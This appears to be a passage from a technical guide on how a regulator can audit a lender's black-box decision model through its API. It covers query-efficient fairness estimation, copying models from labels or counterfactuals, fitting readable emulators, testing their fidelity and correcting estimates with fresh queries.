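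BAFA starts with four queries, one for each combination of group and true answer. In each round it trains two small language models as surrogates, which must both reproduce every score collected so far to within 0.01. Within that limit, the training pushes one surrogate towards the largest possible gap and the other towards the smallest. The midpoint of the two gaps is the estimate, and the distance between them indicates the uncertainty. BAFA then queries the 16 texts on which the surrogates' scores differ most, with extra weight for combinations of group and true answer that it has sampled too little.

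The researchers ran the method 20 times on each of two targets. The first was a hate-speech classifier that they had biased by flipping some of its training labels, more often for comments about Black people than about white people. This gave it a gap of about 0.14. They audited it on about 50,000 comments from news sites. The second was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which estimated from short biographies how likely each person was to be a professor. Its gap between men and women was 0.02 to 0.045 on a sample of 50,000 biographies.

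| Queries until the average error first fell below 0.02 | Comments | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified sampling | 5,956 | 1,748 |
| Two bounding surrogates, stratified queries | 457 | 512 |
| BAFA, with queries chosen by disagreement | 144 | 340 |

BAFA needed about 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling for the comments and 5 times fewer for the biographies. Judging by the middle row, most of the saving came from using surrogates to bound the gap. Choosing queries by disagreement cut the number by a further factor of about 3 for the comments and 1.5 for the biographies.

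The 41-fold figure is uncertain. The 95% interval for stratified sampling on the comments runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries, and BAFA's average error at 250 queries was still 0.020, at the threshold. On the biographies, BAFA did worse than stratified sampling at first, with an average error of 0.098 after 100 queries, compared with 0.058 for stratified sampling. An error of 0.02 is also large for that target, because an auditor who sent no queries and reported "no gap" would have been wrong by only 0.02 to 0.045.

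More seriously for a regulator, BAFA's range often missed the true gap. It contained the gap in 95% of checks on the comments but only 33% on the biographies, where the surrogates were much less like the target. The misses were small, about 0.01 on average, but a range that misses this often can't serve as the error bound in a finding of breach.

A separate surrogate, trained to imitate the target's scores, matched the target's gap only after about 500 to 750 queries. Its scores were close to the target's after a few hundred queries, but its gap often had the right sign and the wrong size. The AUC depends on how cases rank within each group, and a surrogate can be close on most scores while getting many of those rankings wrong.

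After 500 queries, an audit would already have used more queries than BAFA needed in total. In BAFA, therefore, only scores returned by the target constrain the two bounds, and the surrogates' predictions on other texts help to choose the next queries. Choosing queries with a poor surrogate wastes some of them, but using its predictions in place of the target's scores too early gives the wrong gap. For a regulator building an emulator, the result suggests planning for several times as many queries as the gap alone would need.

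BAFA also takes 17 to 40 seconds of computing per query, mostly to retrain the surrogates. If the lender's API is cheap and fast, sending 9,600 random queries is simpler, and the margin of error doesn't depend on a surrogate.

### What each form of answer reveals

The number of queries needed also depends on what the API returns.

| Form of answer | Example | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|
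| Label | "Refuse" | Which side of the boundary the applicant is on |
| Score | 0.46 | How strongly the target favours the applicant |
| Log-probabilities | Approve −0.51, refuse −0.92 | How often the target would give each answer |
| Counterfactual example | "Approve if income were £31,200" | A place where the decision changes |

Scores can be enough to recover a simple model exactly. For example, if the score is a weighted sum of four inputs plus a constant, five suitable queries give enough equations to solve for the four weights and the constant. Labels could only narrow the range of possible values. This method fails if the API rounds its scores heavily or the model is not linear.

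Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities that a language model gives to possible next words. In the table they correspond to a 60% chance of "approve" and a 40% chance of "refuse". To estimate that 60% to within 2 percentage points from the answers alone, the regulator would have to send the same application about 2,300 times.

A counterfactual example is a changed version of the input that gets a different answer. If the API returns the smallest change in income that would reverse the decision, one answer is enough to find the income cut-off. With labels alone, finding the cut-off to within £100 in a range of £25,600 takes eight answers, because each one halves the remaining range.

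An API could also reveal less than a label. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, the auditor submits one applicant from each group and sees only the difference between the two decisions, which is +1, 0 or −1. The average difference over random pairs is the approval gap. In tests on three datasets, an algorithm that actively chose the pairs generally had a smaller error after 1,000 queries than direct sampling or copying the model. Copying did better when the target was one of a limited set of candidates, because the auditor could identify it exactly. Paired answers might suit a platform that worries about its model being copied, but they hide the individual decisions that a regulator needs to train an emulator.

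### Copying from labels alone

Labels are hard to learn from because they change abruptly at the cut-off and don't otherwise vary with distance from it. An applicant just below the cut-off and one far below it both get "refuse". To give the copy a quantity that changes gradually, *Smoothing the Black-Box* (Jiménez and Pujol, 2026) replaces each label with an estimated distance to the nearest point that gets the other label. The distance is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other.

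Measuring the distances takes extra queries. Jiménez and Pujol's more precise algorithm scatters trial points around each input, moves to the nearest one with a different label, and repeats the search at a smaller scale. With 1,000 inputs, 100 trial points and five steps, it needs 501,000 queries. Their faster algorithm labels a small inner cloud and a wider outer cloud of points around each centre, then measures from each inner point to the nearest outer point with a different label. With 100 centres, each with 10 inner points and 100 outer points, it also produces 1,000 distances but needs only 11,000 queries.

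Jiménez and Pujol tested the copies on six datasets with between 2 and 60 inputs. With small and medium numbers of queries, copies trained on distances were usually more faithful than copies trained on labels. With a million points, neural-network copies trained on the plain distances disagreed with the target 4% to 8% more often than copies trained on labels, but made 7% to 17% fewer mistakes on the original task. Training on distances smooths away some of the target's irregularities, which may be errors. An auditor needs the copy to keep those errors, although an owner replacing an old model would welcome their removal.

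Adjusting the amount of smoothing turned the loss of fidelity into a gain of 2% to 4% for the neural networks. Even at the best setting, copies built from boosted decision trees disagreed with the target 14% more often than their label-trained equivalents. This result and the method's assumption that queries are cheap both count against it for a regulator that wants a readable tree. A regulator could still use a neural-network copy as an intermediate step, but would have to account for two sets of errors.

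### Exact copies of tree models

If the target is a decision tree or a combination of trees, counterfactual examples can produce a copy that is certain to be exact. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, treat the set of all possible inputs as a box and divide it up. Suppose the lender uses only income, from £0 to £100,000, and debt, from £0 to £50,000:

1. The auditor sends the application at the centre of the box, with an income of £50,000 and debts of £25,000. The API refuses it and returns the nearest application that it would approve, which has the same income and debts of £20,000.
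2. Only the debt has changed, so the target has a threshold at £20,000. The auditor cuts the box in two there.
3. The auditor does the same in each part, asking for the nearest counterfactual inside that part.
4. If a part contains no counterfactual, every application in it gets the same answer, and that part is finished.

When all the parts are finished, the copy agrees with the target on every possible input. If the auditor runs out of queries before then, the tree is still usable but uncertified.

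The certificate requires each of the target's thresholds to involve a single input, as in ordinary trees, random forests and boosted trees. The API also has to return the nearest counterfactual within whatever part of the input space the auditor specifies, and to report correctly when none exists. If it only searches for a plausible counterfactual and gives up, a result of "none found" does not prove that none exists. In their experiments, Khouna and colleagues used a solver that works directly on the target model, so in a real audit the platform would have to run the solver and the auditor would have to trust the results.

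The number of queries can also explode. If the target has s₁ thresholds on the first input, s₂ on the second and so on, the worst case is

2 × (s₁ + 1) × (s₂ + 1) × … − 1 queries.

Two inputs with ten thresholds apiece need at most 241 queries. With four thresholds per input, five inputs may need 6,249 queries and ten may need almost 20 million. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other method that repeatedly divides the box has a better worst case relative to the fewest queries that could verify the copy.

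The algorithm did much better in typical cases. On trees trained on standard datasets, it needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier exact method, which requires the API to report which branch of the tree each input reaches. For random forests trained on the COMPAS data, the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forests.

An exact copy of a large forest may be a tree with thousands of branches, too many for anyone to read. The regulator can still query this copy without limit and train a small, readable tree on its answers.

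### Running the collection

Because fidelity can differ between groups, the regulator should set a minimum number of queries for each group, whatever method it uses. If the regulator sends 3,000 random applications and group B is 10% of the population, the tree learns from only about 300 group B cases. Sending 1,500 applications from each group gives the tree five times as many. The regulator can then weight group A cases by 1.8 and group B cases by 0.2 when it needs figures for the whole population.

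The regulator should also send some applications twice to find out whether the answers vary. If each of 200 randomly chosen applicants gets the same answer both times, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of applicants would get two different answers. It should leave some time between the two queries, in case the API stores and returns its earlier answer.

If the answers do vary, repeating every query is a poor way to measure the gap. Let N be the number of queries in one group and r the number of times the regulator sends each application. The variance of the estimated approval rate is

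(r × B + W) / N,

where B is the variance of the approval probability between applicants and W is the average variance of the answers to a single application. This is smallest when r is 1, so it is better to query a new applicant than to repeat an old one. Repeats are more useful in active selection, where one wrong answer can eliminate the right model. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. The cost is that the regulator then learns the target's most common answer and loses the probability.

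Each stored answer needs a record of the exact input, time, settings and model version. For the biographies, the BAFA paper used a dated version of GPT-4.1-mini, set its randomness to zero and saved every score under a fixed identifier. If a lender's API doesn't report its model version, the regulator can resend the same 50 applications every day and watch for changes. If several previously stable answers change at once, the lender has probably updated the model, and the answers from before and after the change describe two different targets.

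Rate limits lengthen the audit, which makes an update to the target during it more likely. At 1,000 queries a day, 9,600 queries take ten days. Active selection needs fewer queries but has to wait for each batch's answers before choosing the next batch. BAFA's 340 queries on the biographies took 21 rounds after the first four, with about five minutes of computing per round. If the regulator sends all of group A's applications in the first week and all of group B's in the second, an update in between could look like a gap between the groups. Mixing the groups at random within each day's batch prevents this.

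## Choosing and fitting the interpretable model

Once the regulator has a file of applications and the lender's answers, it has to choose what kind of model to fit to them. The choice limits fidelity no matter how many queries the regulator makes, because some kinds of model can't express some kinds of rule. The choice also determines how much a person can learn by reading the fitted model.

### Four kinds of readable model

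| Kind of model | Expresses easily | Expresses badly | How a person reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Thresholds, and rules that apply only to some applicants | Gradual effects, and sums of several inputs | Follow one path of questions to an answer |
| Rule list | A few exceptions followed by a default | Many overlapping conditions | Go down the list and stop at the first rule that applies |
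| Additive model with pairwise interactions | A curve for each input, and joint effects of chosen pairs | Effects that depend on three or more inputs at once | Look up each contribution on its graph and add them |
| Sum of linear, hinge and product terms | Straight-line effects, changes of slope, simple interactions | Sudden jumps | Put the applicant's values into a formula |

Suppose the lender approves everyone whose debts are less than half their income. A formula with two terms, one for income and one for debts, reproduces this rule exactly. A tree splits on one input at a time, so it approximates the sloping boundary with a staircase. If incomes are spread evenly from £0 to £100,000, and debts evenly and independently from £0 to £50,000, the best possible tree with q splits gives a different decision from the lender for 1 / (2q + 2) of applicants. That is 3.1% with 15 splits, and reducing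 it to 0.2% takes 249.

Trees do better than additive models without interactions when a rule applies only to some people. Suppose the lender deducts 0.8 points from the score of applicants in certain postcodes, but only if their debts exceed £10,000. A tree can represent this rule with two questions, but an additive model without interactions has to give the postcode and the debts separate penalties. If half the applicants live in those postcodes, and half of those inside and half of those outside have debts over £10,000, the closest additive model deducts 0.4 points for each condition and adds 0.2 points to everyone's score. The imitation then deducts 0.2 points from an applicant in one of those postcodes with low debts, although the lender deducts nothing. A person reading the postcode term would wrongly conclude that the lender penalises the postcode by itself. *Considerations When Learning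 Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) describes how, in general, part of an interaction leaks into the single-input curves and the rest remains as an error. Adding one term for the combination of postcode and debts fixes both problems.

Rule lists can be harder to read than trees, despite looking simpler, because each rule applies only to people whom all the earlier rules missed. Bastani and colleagues tested this on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning, using a tree and a shorter rule list that both imitated a model of diabetes risk. On a question that required working out which rules mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the equivalent question about the tree. The tree also imitated the diabetes model more closely.

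However, a tree's questions can change when the regulator refits it. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same target and found that, on average, only 52% of corresponding nodes matched between two trees at a sample size of 2,000, and 67% at 20,000. A regulator should therefore fit several trees to resampled answers and rely only on questions that recur across them.

Additive models have the general form

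score = constant + sum of f(one input) + sum of f(two inputs).

The explainable boosting machine, introduced in *InterpretML* (2019), is a widely used additive model. It builds each curve from many very small trees, so the curve can bend or jump to fit the API's answers. Tan and colleagues chose additive models for their audits partly because there is no obvious way to compare two decision trees.

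A formula works especially well when the field already has one. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, asked three older language models to estimate the kidney function of 20,000 simulated patients from age, sex, a blood test and race. They then fitted the standard medical equation to the answers, including a multiplier for Black patients that medicine has since abandoned. The fitted multiplier raised the estimate by 15.3% for GPT-4, 22.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 15.9% in the abandoned equation. This one coefficient showed how much race changed each model's estimates on average. The formula's smooth estimates did not, however, reproduce the way the language models' estimates clustered at particular values.

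If the regulator has reason to think the lender uses trees, it should try trees first, because Khouna and colleagues found that decision trees and random forests are easier to copy with a model of the same kind.

### A small emulator of the lender

Here is an invented emulator of the lender that uses linear, hinge and product terms. Income and debts are in thousands of pounds, and P is 1 for applicants in a listed group of postcodes and 0 for everyone else:

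log-odds of approval = −1.0 + 0.05 × income − 0.05 × max(income − 50, 0) − 0.08 × debts + 0.10 × years in job − 0.6 × P − 0.04 × debts × P.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of approval. They are 0 when p is 50%, and the emulator approves anyone whose log-odds are above 0. The "max" term is a hinge. It is zero for incomes up to £50,000 and offsets any rise in the income term above that level, so extra income makes no difference.

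Take an applicant in a listed postcode who earns £30,000, owes £10,000 and has been in the same job for four years:

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Constant | −1.0 |
| Income | +1.5 |
| Debts | −0.8 |
| Years in job | +0.4 |
| Listed postcode | −0.6 |
| Debts in a listed postcode | −0.4 |
| Total | −0.9 |

Log-odds of −0.9 mean a 29% probability of approval, so the emulator predicts a refusal. The same person in an unlisted postcode would have log-odds of +0.1, or a 52% probability, and the emulator would predict an approval. Living in a listed postcode lowers this applicant's log-odds by as much as a £20,000 drop in income would. The regulator can check the refusal against the API by submitting two applications that differ only in the postcode.

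Single coefficients can mislead, so it is safer to plot the combined effect of all the terms that contain an input. For example, someone who saw only the −0.6 would underestimate the effect of the postcode, which is −1.0 for an applicant with debts of £10,000 and −1.6 for one with debts of £25,000. Similarly, the hinge's negative coefficient doesn't mean that high incomes count against anyone.

The regulator can also add a term for group membership, even though the lender never receives that information. Tan and colleagues deliberately included protected characteristics in their mimic models. In a logistic regression, this term makes each group's average fitted probability equal its approval rate in the collected answers. If the term's coefficient is large, the other terms are missing something that affects the two groups differently.

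### Two sources of error

An emulator's disagreement rate on new applicants has two parts:

disagreement rate = approximation floor + estimation error.

The approximation floor is the disagreement rate of the best model of the chosen kind and size. In the staircase example, the floor for a tree with 15 questions was 3.1%. Estimation error is the extra disagreement that arises because the regulator has a limited number of answers and picks a model that isn't the best one.

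Learning theory gives a rough idea of how many answers are enough to remove most of the estimation error. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, build on a standard result for a finite set of H candidate models. If a candidate reproduces the target's answers to

m ≥ (1/ε) × ln(H/δ)

random queries without a single mistake, its disagreement rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With 40 possible yes-or-no conditions, the logarithm of the number of trees with 15 questions is about 82.5. A disagreement rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence therefore takes about 8,550 queries. Ozaki and colleagues extend the result to trees that get a few of the answers wrong.

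The guarantee is useful only if such a tree exists. If the lender's model isn't a small tree, probably none of the candidates will reproduce all 8,550 answers. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, considers someone who has the target itself and not just an API. If the simple kind of model can match every possible target as closely as desired, about ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough, however many candidates there are. Otherwise, even with that access, there are cases in which no finite number of examples is enough to find the closest match.

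### Plotting fidelity against queries

To find out which part of the error dominates, the regulator can fit the same kind of model to a growing share of its answers and test each version on answers it has set aside. Two invented lenders show the difference:

| Queries used for fitting | Disagreement, lender 1 | Disagreement, lender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% | 9.0% |
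| 2,000 | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| 4,000 | 2.4% | 6.8% |
| 8,000 | 1.7% | 6.4% |

For both lenders, each doubling of the queries halves the estimation error, so the improvement from the last doubling equals the error that more queries could still remove. Lender 1's rate fell by 0.7 points in the last step, which puts its floor at about 1%, and lender 2's fell by 0.4 points, which puts its floor at about 6%. In less favourable cases, estimation error shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries. The removable error is then about 2.4 times the last improvement, which would put lender 2's floor nearer 5.5%. Either way, a regulator that needs 99% fidelity would not reach it by sending more queries to lender 2.

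It also helps to test the model on the answers used to fit it. If it reproduces those well but does badly on new ones, estimation error is the main problem. The regulator can then collect more answers, especially for branches that few applicants reach, or use a simpler model. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm collects more answers before adding a question to a branch, by generating new inputs that would reach that branch and querying the target with them. Its trees were more faithful than those of CART, a standard tree-growing method, in all 12 additional comparisons.

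If the model does equally badly on both sets of answers, the curve has levelled off for one of three reasons:

- **The model is too simple.** The regulator should allow more questions or terms, add interactions, or try another kind of model.
- **The fitting method missed a better model.** Finding the best small tree can be computationally intractable even with free queries, as *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) proves. Common methods pick one question at a time and may miss good combinations, so it is worth trying a second method.
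- **The auditor lacks an input.** If the lender looks up each applicant's credit history, no model of the application form alone can reproduce its decisions.

Fitting a flexible, unreadable model to the same answers helps to tell these apart. Tan and colleagues' results include examples of different outcomes. The table gives the typical error of each kind of model, in points on the audited score's own scale:

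| Score (scale) | Linear | Additive | Additive with interactions | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (2–36) | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police (0–500) | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| COMPAS (1–10) | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |

For Lending Club, replacing straight lines with curves cut the error by a fifth, and the forest was hardly better than the readable model with interactions. For the Chicago score, the forest had a 15% lower error than the best readable model, so the readable models were too simple. For COMPAS, all four models did about equally badly. Cutting the training data from nearly 7,000 people to 1,000 raised the error only to 2.1, and adding 3,000 people lowered it only to 1.98. Neither more cases nor a more flexible model would have helped much, which fits the earlier evidence that the file lacked characteristics COMPAS uses.

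### A language model as the auditor

Liu and Yang tested whether a language model can write a faithful formula for a black-box model and find the model's faults. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. Their models used 25 clinical inputs to predict death within six months or, separately, death or dependency at six months. For each outcome, they trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. They then made three flawed copies of each of the eight models. One underestimated the risk of a subgroup by 1 log-odds, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had a sudden step of 1 log-odds at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke.

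GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could see only the models' predictions, which it got by sending any inputs it chose to a tool. It could send many inputs at once, so it had far more freedom than a regulator with a few thousand queries. The prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for but didn't mention planted flaws. Each audit produced a list of problems and a formula made of linear, hinge and product terms. For comparison, an analyst fitted a 42-term formula to each model.

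Liu and Yang measured fidelity with R², the share of the variation in the target's scores that the formula accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared differences between the target's scores and their mean).

| Audited models | R², GPT-6 Astra | R², analyst | Average error in log-odds, GPT-6 Astra | Average error in log-odds, analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
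| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 | 0.302 |
| All 32 | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.126 | 0.186 |

GPT-6 Astra's formulas were more faithful on average than the analyst's but had a median of 128 terms, three times as many. Both did worst on the neural networks, although Liu and Yang had expected the tree models to be harder. Access to the internal weights of the two unaltered networks raised R² only from 0.947 to 0.951, which suggests that the form of the formula, or the effort put into fitting it, limited fidelity more than a lack of information did.

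GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%, and listed it first in 68 of them. The three runs on each model always agreed, so they amount to 24 independent cases, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals. A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws, but they wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. A regulator that knows what it is looking for may therefore not need a language model. The experiment doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would find a kind of problem that nobody had named.

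Its other problem reports were much less reliable. Of the checkable reports, 655 (60%) failed a check. Liu and Yang had set the check in advance and expected at most 10% to fail. They explain that the check required an average effect of at least 0.25 log-odds, whereas most reports described one cut-off or one type of patient, often with a small effect. When they re-examined the failures, 412 described a real effect below the threshold. Nearly all of these were small steps in the tree-based models, whose predictions are made of steps. Another 79 were true for at least 5% of patients, and 164 described something that wasn't found in the model. The unaltered models drew an average of 17.3 reports per run, compared with 10.0 for the flawed ones, so a long list of problems isn't a sign of a bad model.

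GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 relationships in the unaltered models that differed from established medical knowledge. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A formula that faithfully describes a model includes the noise the model has learned along with the facts.

### From log-odds to decisions

A small change in log-odds changes a probability p by about p × (1 − p) times that amount. Near 50%, the average error of 0.126 log-odds is therefore 0.25 × 0.126, or about 3 percentage points. Near 10%, it is about 1 point. The neural networks' average error of 0.269 log-odds is almost 7 points near 50%.

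A proxy's errors matter for a decision only if they move an applicant across the cut-off, and R² doesn't measure how often that happens. Suppose the lender's scores have a variance of 1, and a fifth of applicants are within 0.1 of the cut-off. If a proxy's scores for those applicants are all off by 0.2 in the direction of the cut-off, and its other scores are exactly right, it changes a fifth of all decisions. Its mean squared error is only 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008, so its R² is 0.992. Another proxy could have a much lower R² and change no decisions, if it were wrong only about applicants far from the cut-off.

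For a more typical case, suppose the target's and the proxy's scores together follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, with the cut-off in the middle. For a proxy fitted by least squares,

share of decisions changed = arccos(√R²) / π.

An emulator with an R² of 0.976 then differs from the API on about 5% of decisions, and one with an R² of 0.959 differs on about 6.5%. Guaranteeing an error of at most 2 points when group B is 10% of applicants takes 99.8% fidelity, which would need an R² of about 0.99996. A regulator interested in decisions should count the ones that differ directly.

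### How long can a readable model be?

*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) distinguishes two common standards for a readable model: whether a person can grasp it as a whole, and whether a person can understand it part by part. A formula with 128 terms fails the first standard, and Liu and Yang don't expect a clinician to read it at a glance. It comes closer to meeting the second because each input appears in few terms. With 25 inputs and a median of about 25 product terms, an input appears in about two products on average, so a reader who wants to see how age affects the prediction needs only the terms that contain age.

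This kind of formula can support a narrow finding, such as how the lender treats certain postcodes, but it is a poor way to explain the lender's whole policy to a court. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports a user study in which people took longer and made more mistakes as the number of operations in a model increased. Readers can also miss errors in a readable model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and Goldstein (2018) ran experiments with 3,800 participants. People could predict the output of a clear model with few inputs more easily, but seeing a model's workings made them worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. An auditor should therefore test an emulator as well as read it.

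Shortening a model can make it less faithful to the original even when its accuracy barely changes. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) cut a loan-default formula from 42 inputs to about six. Its score for identifying defaulters fell only from 0.886 to 0.885, on a measure where guessing scores 0.10, but it ranked about 8% of pairs of borrowers in the opposite order to the long formula. When they then kept only the direction of each effect, as in "predict default when interest received is high and total payment is low", the score fell to 0.642 and the share of reversed pairs rose to about 22%. A lender might still accept the short formula, but an auditor needs to reproduce the lender's own ranking.

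In their survey, respondents from finance and risk chose this directional rule as the most practical version in 57% of assessments. They hadn't seen how well any version performed, and the version readers like best may not be faithful enough for an audit.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) states the trade-off as a single quantity to minimise:

lack of fidelity + λ × complexity,

where λ sets how much fidelity the designer will give up for a simpler model. In an audit, the question already fixes the accuracy required, so the regulator can fit models of increasing length and choose the shortest one that is accurate enough. If that model is long, grouping its terms by input and plotting each group makes it easier to read.

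### When no readable model is faithful enough

A regulator can narrow the population. An emulator might match the lender well for salaried applicants and badly for the self-employed, whose incomes vary. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes hybrid systems in which a readable model handles one region of inputs and a black box handles the rest. An audit can use the same division, with the emulator for salaried applicants and direct queries for the self-employed. In each group,

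approval rate = share salaried × emulator's rate + share self-employed × sampled rate.

The regulator should define the region by its inputs and report how much of each group the region covers. If the regulator instead dropped the applicants the emulator got wrong, it might drop most of the group B applicants affected by the rule it was looking for.

Another option is to split the population into regions and fit a simple model in each. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four algorithms that do this with a tree whose branches end in linear formulas. In one simulation, the true relationship was linear within each of four regions. With suitable settings, two of the algorithms found four regions every time, while the other two needed many more. In another simulation, two inputs interacted smoothly.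 Two regions accounted for about 96% of the variation in the target's outputs, but reaching 99.9% took about 16. A single formula with one product term could have expressed the same relationship, and the paper recommends trying additive models with pairwise interactions in such cases. Splitting also leaves less data for each model. With six equal regions, 3,000 answers become 500 per region, which increases estimation error even though the lowest error the emulator could reach is smaller.

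Some targets will still be too complicated for an interpretable model to imitate well. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports experiments in which simple linear models and trees became much less faithful as the target neural network grew more complex, even though each had to imitate it only in a small neighbourhood. In such cases, the regulator should measure the gap with direct queries instead of the emulator. It can still use the readable model to suggest where to look, and check each suggestion on the API.

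## Testing the emulator before relying on it

After fitting, the regulator has a readable model and a rough idea of how closely it matches the lender's. To use it in place of the lender's model, the regulator needs an error bound, which must be computed from answers that weren't used to build the emulator.

### Why the test needs fresh queries

The final test of the emulator should use answers from the lender that played no part in fitting or choosing it. A tree with enough branches can give every applicant in the fitting data their own branch, and so match all the lender's answers in that data however badly it does elsewhere. Choosing between trees causes a milder form of the same problem. If the regulator fits 50 trees and keeps the one that does best on some set-aside answers, part of that tree's lead is luck, so its score on those answers overstates its fidelity.

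The test queries must also be random draws from the audit population. In the earlier example of active selection, three trees gave different answers on 700 of 9,700 applications. If one tree is wrong about a third of those 700 and right about the rest, its disagreement rate is 2.4%, but a test on the selected applications would give 33%. A random test sample avoids this bias. According to *Audit Me If You Can*, BAFA's training includes a term that reduces it by accounting for the population's mix of groups and true answers.

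*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) follows the same principle in an experiment that trains a predictor to estimate a model's gap from a limited number of queries. It checks each estimate against the model's gap measured on a separate sample of 10,000 points from the same distribution. That measurement is also inexact, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points when the groups are equal in size and approval rates are near 50%.

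### How many test queries

Suppose the tree's true disagreement rate is d. A random query then shows agreement with probability 1 − d, and n queries in a row show agreement with probability (1 − d)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nd) when d is small. The 95% upper limit is the value of d that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

upper limit = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n.

The regulator therefore needs about 1,500 queries with no disagreements to show that the disagreement rate is below 0.2%, the level that guaranteed an error of at most 2 points when group B was 10% of applicants. To show the same for each group, it needs 1,500 such queries from each. A random sample of 1,500 would include only about 150 members of group B, and finding no disagreements among them would show only that the rate in group B is below 2%.

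A good tree can easily fail this test. If its true rate is 0.1%, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of getting through 1,500 queries without a disagreement. Allowing a few disagreements makes the test fairer but longer:

| Disagreements allowed | Queries needed to show a rate below 0.2% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 22% |
| 1 | 2,370 | 31% |
| 2 | 3,150 | 39% |
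| 5 | 5,260 | 57% |

The regulator has to choose a row before it sends the first query. If it kept going until some run of 1,500 happened to be clean, even a bad tree would pass eventually. Testing many trees also makes it more likely that a bad one passes. If ten trees each have a true rate of exactly 0.2% and each is tested on its own sample, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. To keep that chance below 5%, each tree would need about 2,650 clean queries, although all ten can share the same sample.

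If the regulator cares only about the gap, it needs far fewer queries. The error in the gap is at most D(A) + D(B), and the chance that n queries from each group all come back clean is at most e^(−n × [D(A) + D(B)]). So 3 / n is also an upper limit on the sum of the two rates, and 150 clean queries from each group limit the error to 2 points. That is 300 queries instead of 1,500, because the regulator no longer has to assume that every disagreement is in the smaller group.

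### Correcting the tree with direct queries

A tree that disagrees with the lender on 3% of each group will almost certainly fail all these tests, and its worst-case error in the gap is 6 points. The regulator can still get a precise answer by combining the tree with a small number of new queries:

1. It runs the tree on every application in last year's file, which costs no queries, and computes the tree's gap.
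2. It sends a random sample from each group to the API and computes the tree's mean residual in each.
3. It subtracts the difference between the two mean residuals from the tree's gap.

The correction works because the tree's error in the gap equals the difference in mean residuals. Suppose the tree approves 60% of group A and 54% of group B in the whole file, a gap of 6 points. The regulator then queries 580 applicants from each group and finds 17 disagreements in each:

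| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tree approves | 9 | 15 |
| Only the lender approves | 8 | 2 |
| Mean residual | +0.2 points | +2.2 points |

The corrected gap is 6 − (0.2 − 2.2), or about 8 points. Its 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √[v(A)/n + v(B)/n],

where v(A) and v(B) are the variances of the residuals in each group. A residual is 0 wherever the tree and the lender agree, so its variance can't exceed the disagreement rate. With 3% in each group, a 2-point margin takes 0.06 × (1.96 / 0.02)², or about 580 queries per group. Without the tree, the variance of the lender's decisions can be as high as 0.25, and the regulator would need about 4,800 per group.

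The lender's gap is therefore between 6 and 10 points, which is a breach if the tolerance is 5. The tree alone could not have shown this, because its gap of 6 points has a worst-case error of 6, giving a range from 0 to 12. Nor were the 1,160 answers enough alone, because their margin of error is 5.7 points.

### Where the correction comes from and what it assumes

Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. Machine-learning researchers know it as prediction-powered inference, or PPI (*PPI is the Difference Estimator*, 2026). That name comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. The method needs no assumption about how good the predictions are. An average of predictions alone is untrustworthy because the predictor may be biased, but the average residual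 measures that bias and cancels it (*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, 2026). A bad tree therefore widens the margin of error without biasing the estimate.

The correction assumes that the queried applicants and the file on which the regulator runs the tree represent the same population. If the file holds last year's applicants and the queries come from this year's, the correction measures the tree's error on a different population from the one in the file. The tree must also be independent of the answers used to correct it. The regulator can choose the queries for fitting actively and keep random sampling for the correction. If it samples some kinds of applicant more heavily than others for the correction, it has to weight the residuals to match the population.

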